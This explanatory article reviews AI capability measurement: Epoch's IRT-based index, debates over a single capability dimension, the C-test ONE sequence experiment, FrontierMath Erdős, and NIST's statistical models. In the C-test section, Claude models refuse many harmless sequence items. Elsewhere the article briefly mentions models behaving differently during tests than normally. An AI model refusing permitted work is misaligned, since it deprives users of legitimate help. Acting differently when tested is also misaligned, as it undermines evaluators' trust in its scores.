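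As with any IRT scale, the zero and the unit are a matter of choice. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a sentence comprehension test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Its staff said in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that they roughly planned to keep those two values as they added benchmarks.

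A score of 150 means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, because it always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor.

### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose an old model has been tested only on an easy benchmark, and a new model only on a hard one. A third model, the link, has been tested on both.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
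|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Link | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 73% |

Let both slopes be 1, and let the easy benchmark have a difficulty of 0. The old model scored 50% on it, so its capability is 0. The link's capability is 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. The link scored 27% on the hard benchmark, and σ(−1) is 0.27, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3, one unit above the link's capability. The new model scored 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 4, one unit above that difficulty and four units above the old model's capability. The equation predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old model would score 5% on the hard one.

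An error in the link's scores affects every estimate that depends on them. If the link had memorised some answers and scored 95% on the easy benchmark, its capability would be estimated at 2.9. The estimated difficulty of the hard benchmark would rise by the same amount as the link's capability, and the new model's lead would grow to 4.9 units, although neither of the two models had changed.

These four scores also aren't enough to estimate the slopes. If the hard benchmark's slope were 0.5, the same results would put the new model at 6. To estimate the slope, Epoch needs results on the hard benchmark from several models whose capabilities are known from other tests. This is one reason it requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

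Changes in the tests affect the joint fit less than they affect composite scores. Artificial Analysis, which also ranks models, twice revised the tests in its index around the release of GPT-6 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 66 to 53 points in about a week and Astra fell from 61 to 53, so a five-point lead became a tie. When Epoch adds a hard benchmark, the fit can attribute low scores to the benchmark's difficulty rather than to the models. Epoch's scores still shift slightly, because every new result changes the whole fit.

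### Recent scores

The table shows some of Epoch AI's scores for models released in 2025, from *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixes its score.

| Model | Released | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August | 150.0 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |
| o3-pro | June | 148.8 | 146.9 to 153.7 |
| Grok 4 | July | 147.4 | 144.6 to 150.0 |
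| o3 | April | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 146.4 | 143.1 to 148.9 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of these models could easily be different. Gaps between generations are much clearer. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and in September 2026 Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167. If five points still correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 means a horizon about ten times as long.

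Epoch also calculates the index for single fields. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Other comparisons had shown the two models as nearly equal, but some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The gap became visible on new, harder benchmarks.

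Most of the fifteen benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. An attacker also has to discover weaknesses, but Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for doing this in source code. The cyber index therefore mainly measures exploit building, and Epoch drew no firm conclusion about how much better Mythos Preview was at discovery.

### How far the results depend on the method

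Ho and colleagues tested whether their choices had affected the results. In one test, they hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points, which is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one but too rough to replace testing when two models are close.

The growth rate is more stable. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the published scale. When the researchers re-estimated the rate a hundred times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the anchor benchmark or the minimum number of results per model also had little effect on the rate.

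They also looked for signs that developers had trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Using benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they fitted the index once to those that developers report in their announcements and once to those that developers don't report. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only nine or ten benchmarks in each group, the statistical test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

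The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is less certain because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, scores of 1% and 2% imply difficulties 0.7 units apart, which is more than a year of progress. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for such benchmarks are probably too high.

Another weakness is that the index uses only the average score on each benchmark, because developers often don't publish results for individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two halves and entering both would double its influence without adding any questions.

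To check what the index measures, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. This supports the index, but less strongly than it seems to, because both measures have risen steadily since 2023, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if they measure different abilities. A better check would compare models released in the same few months.

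### The evidence for and against a single dimension

Early factor analyses of language models produced different results. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

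Ho and colleagues cite a more recent analysis, done in 2025 by Greg Burnham of Epoch, that uses nearly the same data as the index. Burnham looked for the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models, and found that two combinations explained most of it. One was roughly the capability that the index estimates. He called the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

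The index's errors follow the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. So a single score predicts most benchmark results fairly well, and much of its error depends on what each company trains its models to do.

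A single dimension may also hide differences within one field. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning problems to 11 openly available models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). For some problems, the models had to work out whether an action was possible in the current situation, or what it would change. For others, they had to work out whether any sequence of actions could lead to a certain situation, or which conditions every successful plan must meet along the way. The models answered directly, after reasoning step by step, or with software that let them keep notes in files. Each combination of model and method counted as a separate test-taker.

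The researchers compared statistical models with one to four abilities. With two, the abilities can either add up or multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a test-taker with abilities θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = −2 attempts an item whose difficulties are all 0. If the abilities are added, the strong one offsets the weak one and the chance of success is 50%. If the chances of success for each ability are multiplied instead, the result is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%.

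The multiplying model with two abilities had the best balance of fit and simplicity. It correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for the model with one ability. The gain was small, but the two abilities behaved very differently. The ability to judge single actions and their effects improved with model size and with step-by-step reasoning, while the ability to work out what is reachable hardly improved. For seven of the eight models that could use the software, keeping notes gave no better overall accuracy than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. If the ability to work out what is reachable also hardly improves in larger models, a rising planning score could hide this.

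The result of this comparison could have other explanations. The adding model has no item-specific weights for the abilities, so it uses only their sum, a single number, and could hardly have fit better than the one-ability model. The one-ability model treats all items as equally discriminating, so items on which success rises only slowly with ability could look as if they required a separate ability. A one-ability model with varying discrimination would have tested this, but the main comparison didn't include one.

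### Why models are an unusual population

The result of a factor analysis depends on the sample. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Training could similarly cause AI models' scores on different benchmarks to correlate.

Suppose coding and translation are unrelated skills, but both improve with the scale of training. Each score is then the sum of a part due to scale and a part specific to the skill. If the part due to scale has a standard deviation of 3 across models and the specific parts each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two scores is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among models trained at the same scale, the correlation is zero. An analyst who mixed small and large models would find a strong general factor even though no common mental ability produced it.

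Scale accounts for part of what the index measures. Ho and colleagues found that, in three families of Meta's Llama models, models trained with ten times as much computation scored 0.3 to 0.5 units higher, equivalent to between half a year and a year of progress at the frontier. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a few components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. Within certain model families, those components rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Better data and training methods also tend to improve many skills together.

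The cause of the general factor hardly matters for predicting scores as long as developers keep improving everything at once. It does matter for a model trained very heavily in one field, because a high score in that field would no longer imply high scores in others.

The sample of models is also small, and the models aren't independent. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking the same model a question many times makes that model's result more precise but doesn't add another model to the sample. Many of the models are versions of one another, and companies train them on much of the same text. If 100 models fell into ten families of ten, and models within a family correlated at 0.8, the standard formula for clustered samples would count them as about 12 independent models.

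The models are not a random sample. Developers decide which ones to release and which results to publish, and Ho and colleagues then favored widely cited models and left out systems built for a single benchmark. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and uses independent rankings, which reduces the effect of selective reporting. It also notes some evidence that developers of openly available models train harder for benchmarks. If so, the index would understate the gap between those models and the others.

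### Getting more information from each model

Statisticians can partly make up for a shortage of test-takers with prior assumptions, such as the penalty in Ho and colleagues' calculation. Huang and colleagues gave each type of planning problem a common difficulty and let individual items deviate from it, so they didn't have to estimate 1,040 separate difficulties from a few dozen test-takers' results. With so few test-takers, however, the assumption can strongly influence the result.

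Another approach uses the probability that a language model gives to the correct option on a multiple-choice question. A model that gives the correct option 45% and one that gives it 95% may both choose it, and ordinary IRT would treat them alike. Takayama and Shimizu replace the 1 or 0 in the two-parameter IRT model with this probability, and their method can also include language models for which only right-or-wrong answers are available. In their simulations, adding test-takers with known probabilities improved the estimates of item difficulty and discrimination more than adding the same number with only right-or-wrong answers. Adding noisy right-or-wrong answers to precise probabilities could even make the estimates worse if every answer had the same weight.

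The simulations were set up so that the probabilities were less noisy and both kinds of answer reflected the same ability. The second condition may not hold in real data. When Takayama and Shimizu combined two public collections of results on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, they found systematic differences in estimated ability between the two testing procedures. The method is also least useful for the most capable systems, because companies often don't reveal the probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability for each option.

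For such models, researchers can use the length of the reasoning. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapted a method that psychologists use for response times. They combined an ordinary IRT model for right and wrong answers with an equation for the length T of a model's written reasoning:

log T = ω − φτ + noise

Here ω is how much reasoning the item usually elicits, τ is the model's "speed", meaning its tendency to reason briefly, and φ is how strongly the item's reasoning length depends on speed. The method also estimates the correlation ρ between speed and ability. If ρ were −0.7, knowing a model's speed exactly would cut the uncertainty about its ability, measured as a variance, by ρ², or 49%, before the analyst looked at any answers.

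Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of mathematics competition problems. More able models reasoned at greater length on all four. Including reasoning length in the estimates improved predictions for unseen items, made the rankings more consistent across the sets and reduced the number of items and models needed for good estimates.

The correlation between length and ability may not last, though, because developers also work to shorten reasoning. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on one of OpenAI's internal tests while producing 22% less output. A method that treats long reasoning as a sign of ability would lower its estimate for such a model. Reasoning length is therefore safer for comparing models within a generation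 than across generations.

### The case for an explicit theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that testers should first state what they mean by capability and how it produces right answers. They contrast capability benchmarks with an algorithm that detects a rare disease. The algorithm's purpose is clear, so people can see that plain accuracy is a poor measure, since an algorithm that never detects the disease would be right nearly every time. A benchmark for "general understanding" has no such agreed purpose. Its score is evidence of a capability only if one assumes a theory linking the two, which testers usually leave unstated.

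Jo and Wilson describe several candidate measurement models. Reporting the average score amounts to classical test theory, in which a score is a true value plus random error and all questions count equally. Item response theory weights the questions, so two AI models with the same average can have different estimated abilities. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction. A pupil with both skills may still slip, and one without them may guess correctly, but skill at addition doesn't make up for being unable to subtract. In other versions, any one of several skills is enough because there are several ways to solve the problem.

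All these theories come from human testing and treat errors as random. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems' errors are often systematic. A model may do worse because of how a question is phrased, what instructions come before it, or how its operator has set the randomness of its answers. Using a thousand questions instead of a hundred reduces random error, but not a bias caused by phrasing that all the questions share. To measure that bias, a tester has to phrase each question in several ways.

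Jo and Wilson ask testers to document their assumptions on an "Evaluation Card" so that others can challenge them, but don't claim that one theory is correct. The cards would make disagreements easier to see, but results often can't settle them. For example, Ho and colleagues also fitted their data with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the hidden scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. The two fits differ most for models near the top of a benchmark, which are the strongest ones.

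By this standard, the ECI does fairly well, because Ho and colleagues say that it reduces capability to one number and that they chose this for simplicity. The assumption matters more when decisions depend on the score. Anthropic uses its own version of the index in assessing risk, and one proposal for the AI Act would classify models by the main components of their benchmark results. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A model exceptional at biology and mediocre at everything else could therefore stay below a threshold on the general index, even if biology was the reason for having the threshold.

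## Items beyond today's systems: the C-test ONE experiment

Analysts can estimate an item's difficulty from answers only if some test-takers get it right. If a hundred AI models all fail an item, analysts can't tell whether it is slightly too hard for the best of them or far beyond all of them. Nor can they use human working times or success rates to rank problems that no living person can solve. To measure systems stronger than today's, a tester needs the right answer to each item and must know how hard the item is before anyone has solved it.

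Testers can set very hard questions and still know the answers by using inverse problems, which require working back from a result to what produced it. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product can take impractically long. A tester who starts from a rule, runs it and shows only the output already has the answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), an October 2026 preprint, uses this approach to build C-test ONE, a set of sequences to continue. A small language model acts as examiner for much stronger ones, and the difficulty of each sequence comes from the rule behind it.

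### From letter series to universal intelligence

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado devised the original C-test in 1998 (the C stands for comprehension). Its items look like the letter series in IQ tests. Psychologists find out how hard those series are by trying them on people, whereas the C-test based difficulty on the length of the shortest computer program that generates the series, with an allowance for how long the program runs. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) described it as the only formal definition of intelligence known to have produced a usable test. It also reported the criticism that the test is static, since the test-taker only looks at a sequence and never acts on anything.

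Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter included action in their 2007 definition of universal intelligence. They imagined placing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate and adding up its results:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Here V(μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts for 1/1,024 as much. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no algorithm can find K in every case. Hernández-Orallo also objects that simple, uninteresting environments dominate the total. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) reproduces Legg and Hutter's comparison, which lists the C-test as the universal test for passive environments.

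Another weakness of the 1998 test was that its programs ran on a minimal imaginary computer with no information about the world. A program to generate the months of the year would have had to spell out all twelve names, so a sequence that most children can continue would have counted as very hard. C-test ONE replaces that computer with a language model, which already encodes the names of the months, the planets and the kings of England.

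### Difficulty in bits

The measure of difficulty is a version of *Kt*, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973:

Kt = the smallest value of c(p) + log₂ τ(p)

In C-test ONE, p is a description in ordinary language, such as a hint or a full rule. The examiner, which Hernández-Orallo calls the reference machine, reads the start of the sequence together with p and tries to continue it. The description's size in bits is c(p), and τ(p) is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the examiner uses. The item's difficulty is the smallest total among the descriptions that lead the examiner to the right continuation.

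If the examiner gives a description a probability of P, the description's length is −log₂ P bits, so a probability of one in eight gives a length of 3 bits. Predictable words therefore add fewer bits than surprising ones. The examiner has already read the start of the sequence, which makes some hints more predictable. For example, a mention of the planets adds very little after "Mercury, Venus, Earth".

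Suppose the best hint takes 40 bits to specify and the examiner then uses 1,024 tokens. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the tokens add 10 bits, for a difficulty of 50 bits. By Levin's result, a solver that tries descriptions systematically, giving more running time to the likelier ones, will find this one within about 2⁴⁰ × 1,024 = 2⁵⁰ steps, or roughly a quadrillion. Each further bit of difficulty doubles the search, whether it comes from a less likely hint or from twice as much reasoning.

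Language models don't search in this systematic way, so the doubling doesn't directly apply to them. A model whose ability is 20 bits above another's can solve items for which the systematic search takes a million times longer, but it isn't necessarily a million times more capable.

### Making sure there is one right answer

A long-standing problem with sequence puzzles is that several rules can fit the same terms. Take "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The obvious rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", so Albania comes next. But "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy, except Albania" also fits, and continues with Greece. A rule that lists the five countries and then adds anything else fits too.

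An item is *unquestionable* if every rule that fits the visible terms, and is only slightly longer in bits than the shortest correct rule, gives the same continuation. The margin is the length of the shortest exception clause, which is about 21 bits for the main examiner, Qwen3-14B, a small, openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A rule with "except Albania" added to it is therefore too long to count as a rival.

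Showing more terms rules out the plain list as a rival to the rule, because the list grows with every term while the rule stays the same length. For Qwen3-14B, a list takes about 121 bits plus typically 4 bits per term, although the number of bits per term varies widely between kinds of sequence. If the shortest correct rule takes 130 bits, the list stops being a rival once 121 + 4L is greater than 130 + 21, where L is the number of visible terms, so eight terms are needed.

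For this check, the examiner calculates each rule's complexity without having seen the sequence. If the examiner had seen it, a rule that just lists the terms would have almost no complexity, and would remain a possible explanation however many terms were visible.

### From 151 items to 51

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, writes the items. It receives a theme, a number of facts that the rule should draw on and a number of transformations to apply. For the theme "months of the year", it wrote a rule that reverses each month's name, keeps the first three letters and appends the month's number. The sequence begins "yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5".

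Gemini then validates each item by running the rule again in separate sessions. An item passes only if the rule keeps producing the same sequence, and 107 of the 151 items passed.

To check that an item is unquestionable, Gemini writes rival rules that match the visible terms and then diverge, and Qwen3-14B measures their encoded length in bits. The pipeline starts with five visible terms and, if a rival is too short, tries again with more, up to 60. The months sequence passed with five. Its shortest correct rule was 128 bits, which set the minimum for rivals at 149 bits, and the shortest rival was almost 160 bits. In all, 71 items passed.

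Certification sets the difficulty. Qwen3-14B receives the visible terms with one description at a time and has to produce up to 20 more. The table shows its attempts at the months sequence.

| Description | Cost in bits | Tokens used | Correct terms out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| "nth month" | 38.4 | 6,000 | 4 |
| "Month names reversed" | 39.5 | 1,792 | 20 |
| "English month names reversed" | 44.2 | 2,496 | 20 |

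The third description gives the lowest total, 50.3 bits, which is the item's difficulty. Its 1,792 tokens contribute 10.8 of those bits. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B missed the months and searched for numerical differences between the letters. It could still certify the item, because following a hint is much easier than discovering the rule. An examiner can therefore set questions that it can't answer unaided. Qwen3-14B certified 51 items, and the other 20 dropped out because no description led it to the right continuation.

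The test-takers are given only the visible terms and must continue the sequence with the next five, all correct. Each of the twelve models had three attempts at every item. The six strongest continued the months sequence correctly every time. The most common wrong answer repeated the five groups of letters with new numbers ("yra6, yra7, hcr8" and so on).

### How the twelve models did

Success fell steadily as difficulty rose.

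| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67). This is a strong result because the difficulties didn't depend on the tested models' answers. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%, as in ADeLe. This was about 160 bits for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models. For the ten models that Epoch's index also covers, the rank correlation between ability and the index was +0.76.

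GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these two values a "supraintelligence window" because it contains items that the examiner can certify and the strongest model mostly fails.

One item in this range, at 303 bits, pairs the colors of snooker balls with numbers, as in "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". To get each number, the rule multiplies the term's position by the ball's point value, squares the result and adds up its digits. It then adds the position, reverses the digits and halves the number if it is even. Brown is the fourth term and is worth 4 points, so the product is 16, and its square is 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13, adding 4 gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71, which is odd, so it is not halved. Nearly all the models continued the colors correctly from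 60 visible terms, but none of the 36 attempts got the numbers right.

Simpler measures predicted success almost as well as Kt did. Leaving out the reasoning tokens changed the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78, and the number of characters in the simplest full description of the sequence reached −0.70. The character counts did clearly worse when another small model, Phi-4-reasoning, was the examiner, so weighting the words seems to add something. But the experiment gives little evidence for the running-time part of Levin's formula. Hernández-Orallo expects running time to matter more for tasks that need far more reasoning.

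### How firm the top of the scale is

The range from 190 to 380 bits contains only ten items, and only one of them is above 303. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts. With so few items, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 3% to 56%, so the exact start of the range is uncertain. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the twelve models, and it might solve more.

On five of these ten items, no model gave a correct answer even once. The rated difficulties of these five run from 192 to 303 bits, but the results can't yet show whether the 303-bit item is harder than the 192-bit one. Future models will allow a clear test, because they should generally start solving the lower-rated items first if the ratings are right.

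Some ratings are probably too high, because the examiner tries a limited number of descriptions and can miss one that would give a lower rating. It also has to spell out any facts it lacks, which raises the rating. Two items rated at 237 and 242 bits seem to have been overrated. The six strongest models answered them correctly on 78% and 61% of their attempts, and a longer search lowered both ratings.

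A rating can also be far too low. For example, a rule could produce numbers with a cryptographic function, which is easy to state and run but designed to be practically impossible to work out from its output. Qwen3-14B can't calculate these functions, so it wouldn't certify such an item, but a more powerful examiner might.

Ratings also depend on the examiner. The months sequence is rated at 50 bits with Qwen3-14B as the examiner, but at 114 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning, because those two needed the whole rule. The three examiners ranked the test-takers in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. But the test-takers' abilities in bits were about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B, so "160 bits" means little unless the tester also names the examiner.

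Choosing a weaker examiner also lowers the maximum item difficulty. Qwen3-8B certified only 32 items, none above 190 bits, and the strongest models still did well on the hardest of them. Only Qwen3-14B certified the ten items in the top range. Hernández-Orallo suggests a staircase of examiners to cover wider ranges, but nobody has shown how much weaker than the test-taker an examiner can be and still follow rules hard enough to test it.

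Hernández-Orallo found that three of the 51 items had more than one reasonable answer despite the checks. In one, the rule used only the last digit of each Fibonacci number (each number in that series is the sum of the two before it). The five visible terms all came from numbers below 10, so continuing with the full numbers was just as reasonable. Removing the three items would have strengthened the correlation to −0.84, but he kept them because he had looked for them only after seeing the results.

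The study's only author co-invented the original test, and independent researchers have not yet repeated the study. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the items, ran the rules and marked the answers. It also took the test, though the author found little sign that its other roles had helped it. Anthropic's models often refused the stranger sequences, so he used a setting that passes refused requests to another model. That model gave about two-fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1, so Fable's score partly reflects a different system. The code and items are public, and he estimates that the Gemini calls for 100 new valid items would cost about $140, so other researchers could check much of this cheaply. Using new items would also avoid contamination, which occurs when models have seen test items in training.

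It is less clear how well the score predicts a model's performance on other tasks. All the items are sequences in English, and most draw on Western culture. Finding the snooker rule takes persistence with arbitrary arithmetic, which may have little to do with designing an experiment or breaking into a computer network. The agreement with Epoch's index is only weak evidence of wider relevance, because the ten models differ so much in overall strength. There is no evidence yet that a higher score on C-test ONE predicts success on tasks with serious consequences. A study could test whether it does by comparing models with similar scores on the index but different abilities in bits.

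### Unsolved problems as test items

Mathematics already has unanswered questions that are worth solving in their own right. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 of them into a benchmark for Epoch AI. All are conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. The check is reliable even if no mathematician has yet understood the proof.

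Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, so the benchmark couldn't distinguish between them. C-test ONE also has items that such models can solve, so it can place them at different points, with GPT-5.6 Sol at about 160 bits and Fable 5.1 at about 140.

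Nobody knew in advance how hard the 68 conjectures were for AI. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and calls the choice "very personal and subjective". In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once. It solved one of them, a question about coloring infinite graphs, in all six attempts, once for just $47, although nothing in the benchmark had marked that question as easier than the rest. All 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures failed.

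The age of a problem wasn't a reliable guide either. Erdős posed one of the five in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling each time gives a set of n numbers, the largest of which is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n, however large n gets. Astra proved him wrong in two of four attempts, the cheaper of which cost $405. That was over the benchmark's limit, so the result didn't count towards its score.

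The word "open" can also mislead. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), an open problem on Bloom's website is roughly one for which at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. They therefore chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Solving one of these is more impressive, but choosing problems this way doesn't place them on a scale of difficulty.

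Failures are hard to interpret too. A model may find a valid argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean, particularly if Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument needs. Some conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's basic assumptions. Other benchmarks avoid formal proofs by asking for an object that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties, but the object may not exist. Epoch estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems in another of its benchmarks, FrontierMath: Open Problems, have no solution in the required form. Questions from outside mathematics can be even harder to mark. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) criticises UQ, a set of unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange websites, for ambiguous questions and unreliable checking.

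Unsolved problems also stop being useful test items once their solutions are published. Solutions to two of the problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) were published while the paper was still in preparation. To avoid contamination, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping solved problems and comparing all the models on those that remain. C-test ONE can replace its items on demand, whereas mathematicians need years to accumulate a new set of important conjectures.

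First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom also discuss, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so the people who solved each problem know how hard it was for them. In the second round, thirty experts refereed 39 submissions, and at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. This method lets experts judge new work carefully, but it requires mathematicians who can solve each problem before the AI does.

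## Checking whether a reported score can be trusted

People who rely on a test score have rarely seen the test. They may not know how large the margin of error should be, whether the model was trained on the questions, or whether it behaved during the test as it normally would. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on the first two problems. A group that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute has used item response theory (IRT) on the third.

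### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report under the same name. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

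Suppose that a benchmark has 100 questions, and that a model always gets 70 of them right, always gets 20 wrong and gets the other ten right half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 75%. If a tester runs the benchmark once, only the ten unstable questions can move the score, so the standard error is

√(10 × 0.25)/100 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Generalized accuracy is less certain, because another 100 questions of the same kind might have included more that the model can't answer. Its standard error is

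√(0.75 × 0.25/100) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

The 95% margins are about twice as large, at 3 points for benchmark accuracy and 8.5 for generalized accuracy. Running the benchmark ten times would shrink the first margin to 1 point but the second only to 8, because repetition adds no new questions.

Testers often use the second formula without deciding which accuracy they mean. If they mean benchmark accuracy, its margin is too wide. The opposite mistake is to use the narrow margin for a claim about questions outside the benchmark. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company choosing between them for its own work needs generalized accuracy, so the difference in benchmark accuracy is not enough reason to prefer either one.

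Even the wider margin assumes that the benchmark's questions are a fair sample of some population of questions, which may be an unusual one. GPQA-Diamond, for example, contains only graduate-level science questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models). A result on GPQA-Diamond therefore extends at most to questions that would pass the same filter, not to science in general.

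### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues also analyse the results with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a kind of regression in which some of the quantities are random draws from a population. A simple version for test questions looks like the Rasch model:

P = σ(θ − b), where b follows a bell curve with standard deviation s

An ordinary Rasch analysis estimates the difficulty b of each test item. The mixed model also estimates s, the spread of difficulties in the population that the items came from, which lets us calculate how a model would do on new questions from the same population. Generalized accuracy is the average of P over the bell curve of difficulties. With θ = 1.5, an average difficulty of 0 and s = 2, a model has an 82% chance on a question of average difficulty, but its generalized accuracy is only about 72%. It is lower because 82% is already close to the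 maximum of 100%, so harder questions reduce the model's chance more than easier ones raise it.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same generalized accuracies as simpler methods, with narrower margins. The narrower margins come from additional assumptions, such as the bell curve. If those are wrong, the margin may surround the wrong value, although the method offers some ways to check the assumptions.

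The estimates showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. But the median difficulty was nearly the same for questions that their writers had labelled hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and suitable for experts. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a test designer can't count on making a benchmark harder for AI by asking writers for expert-level questions.

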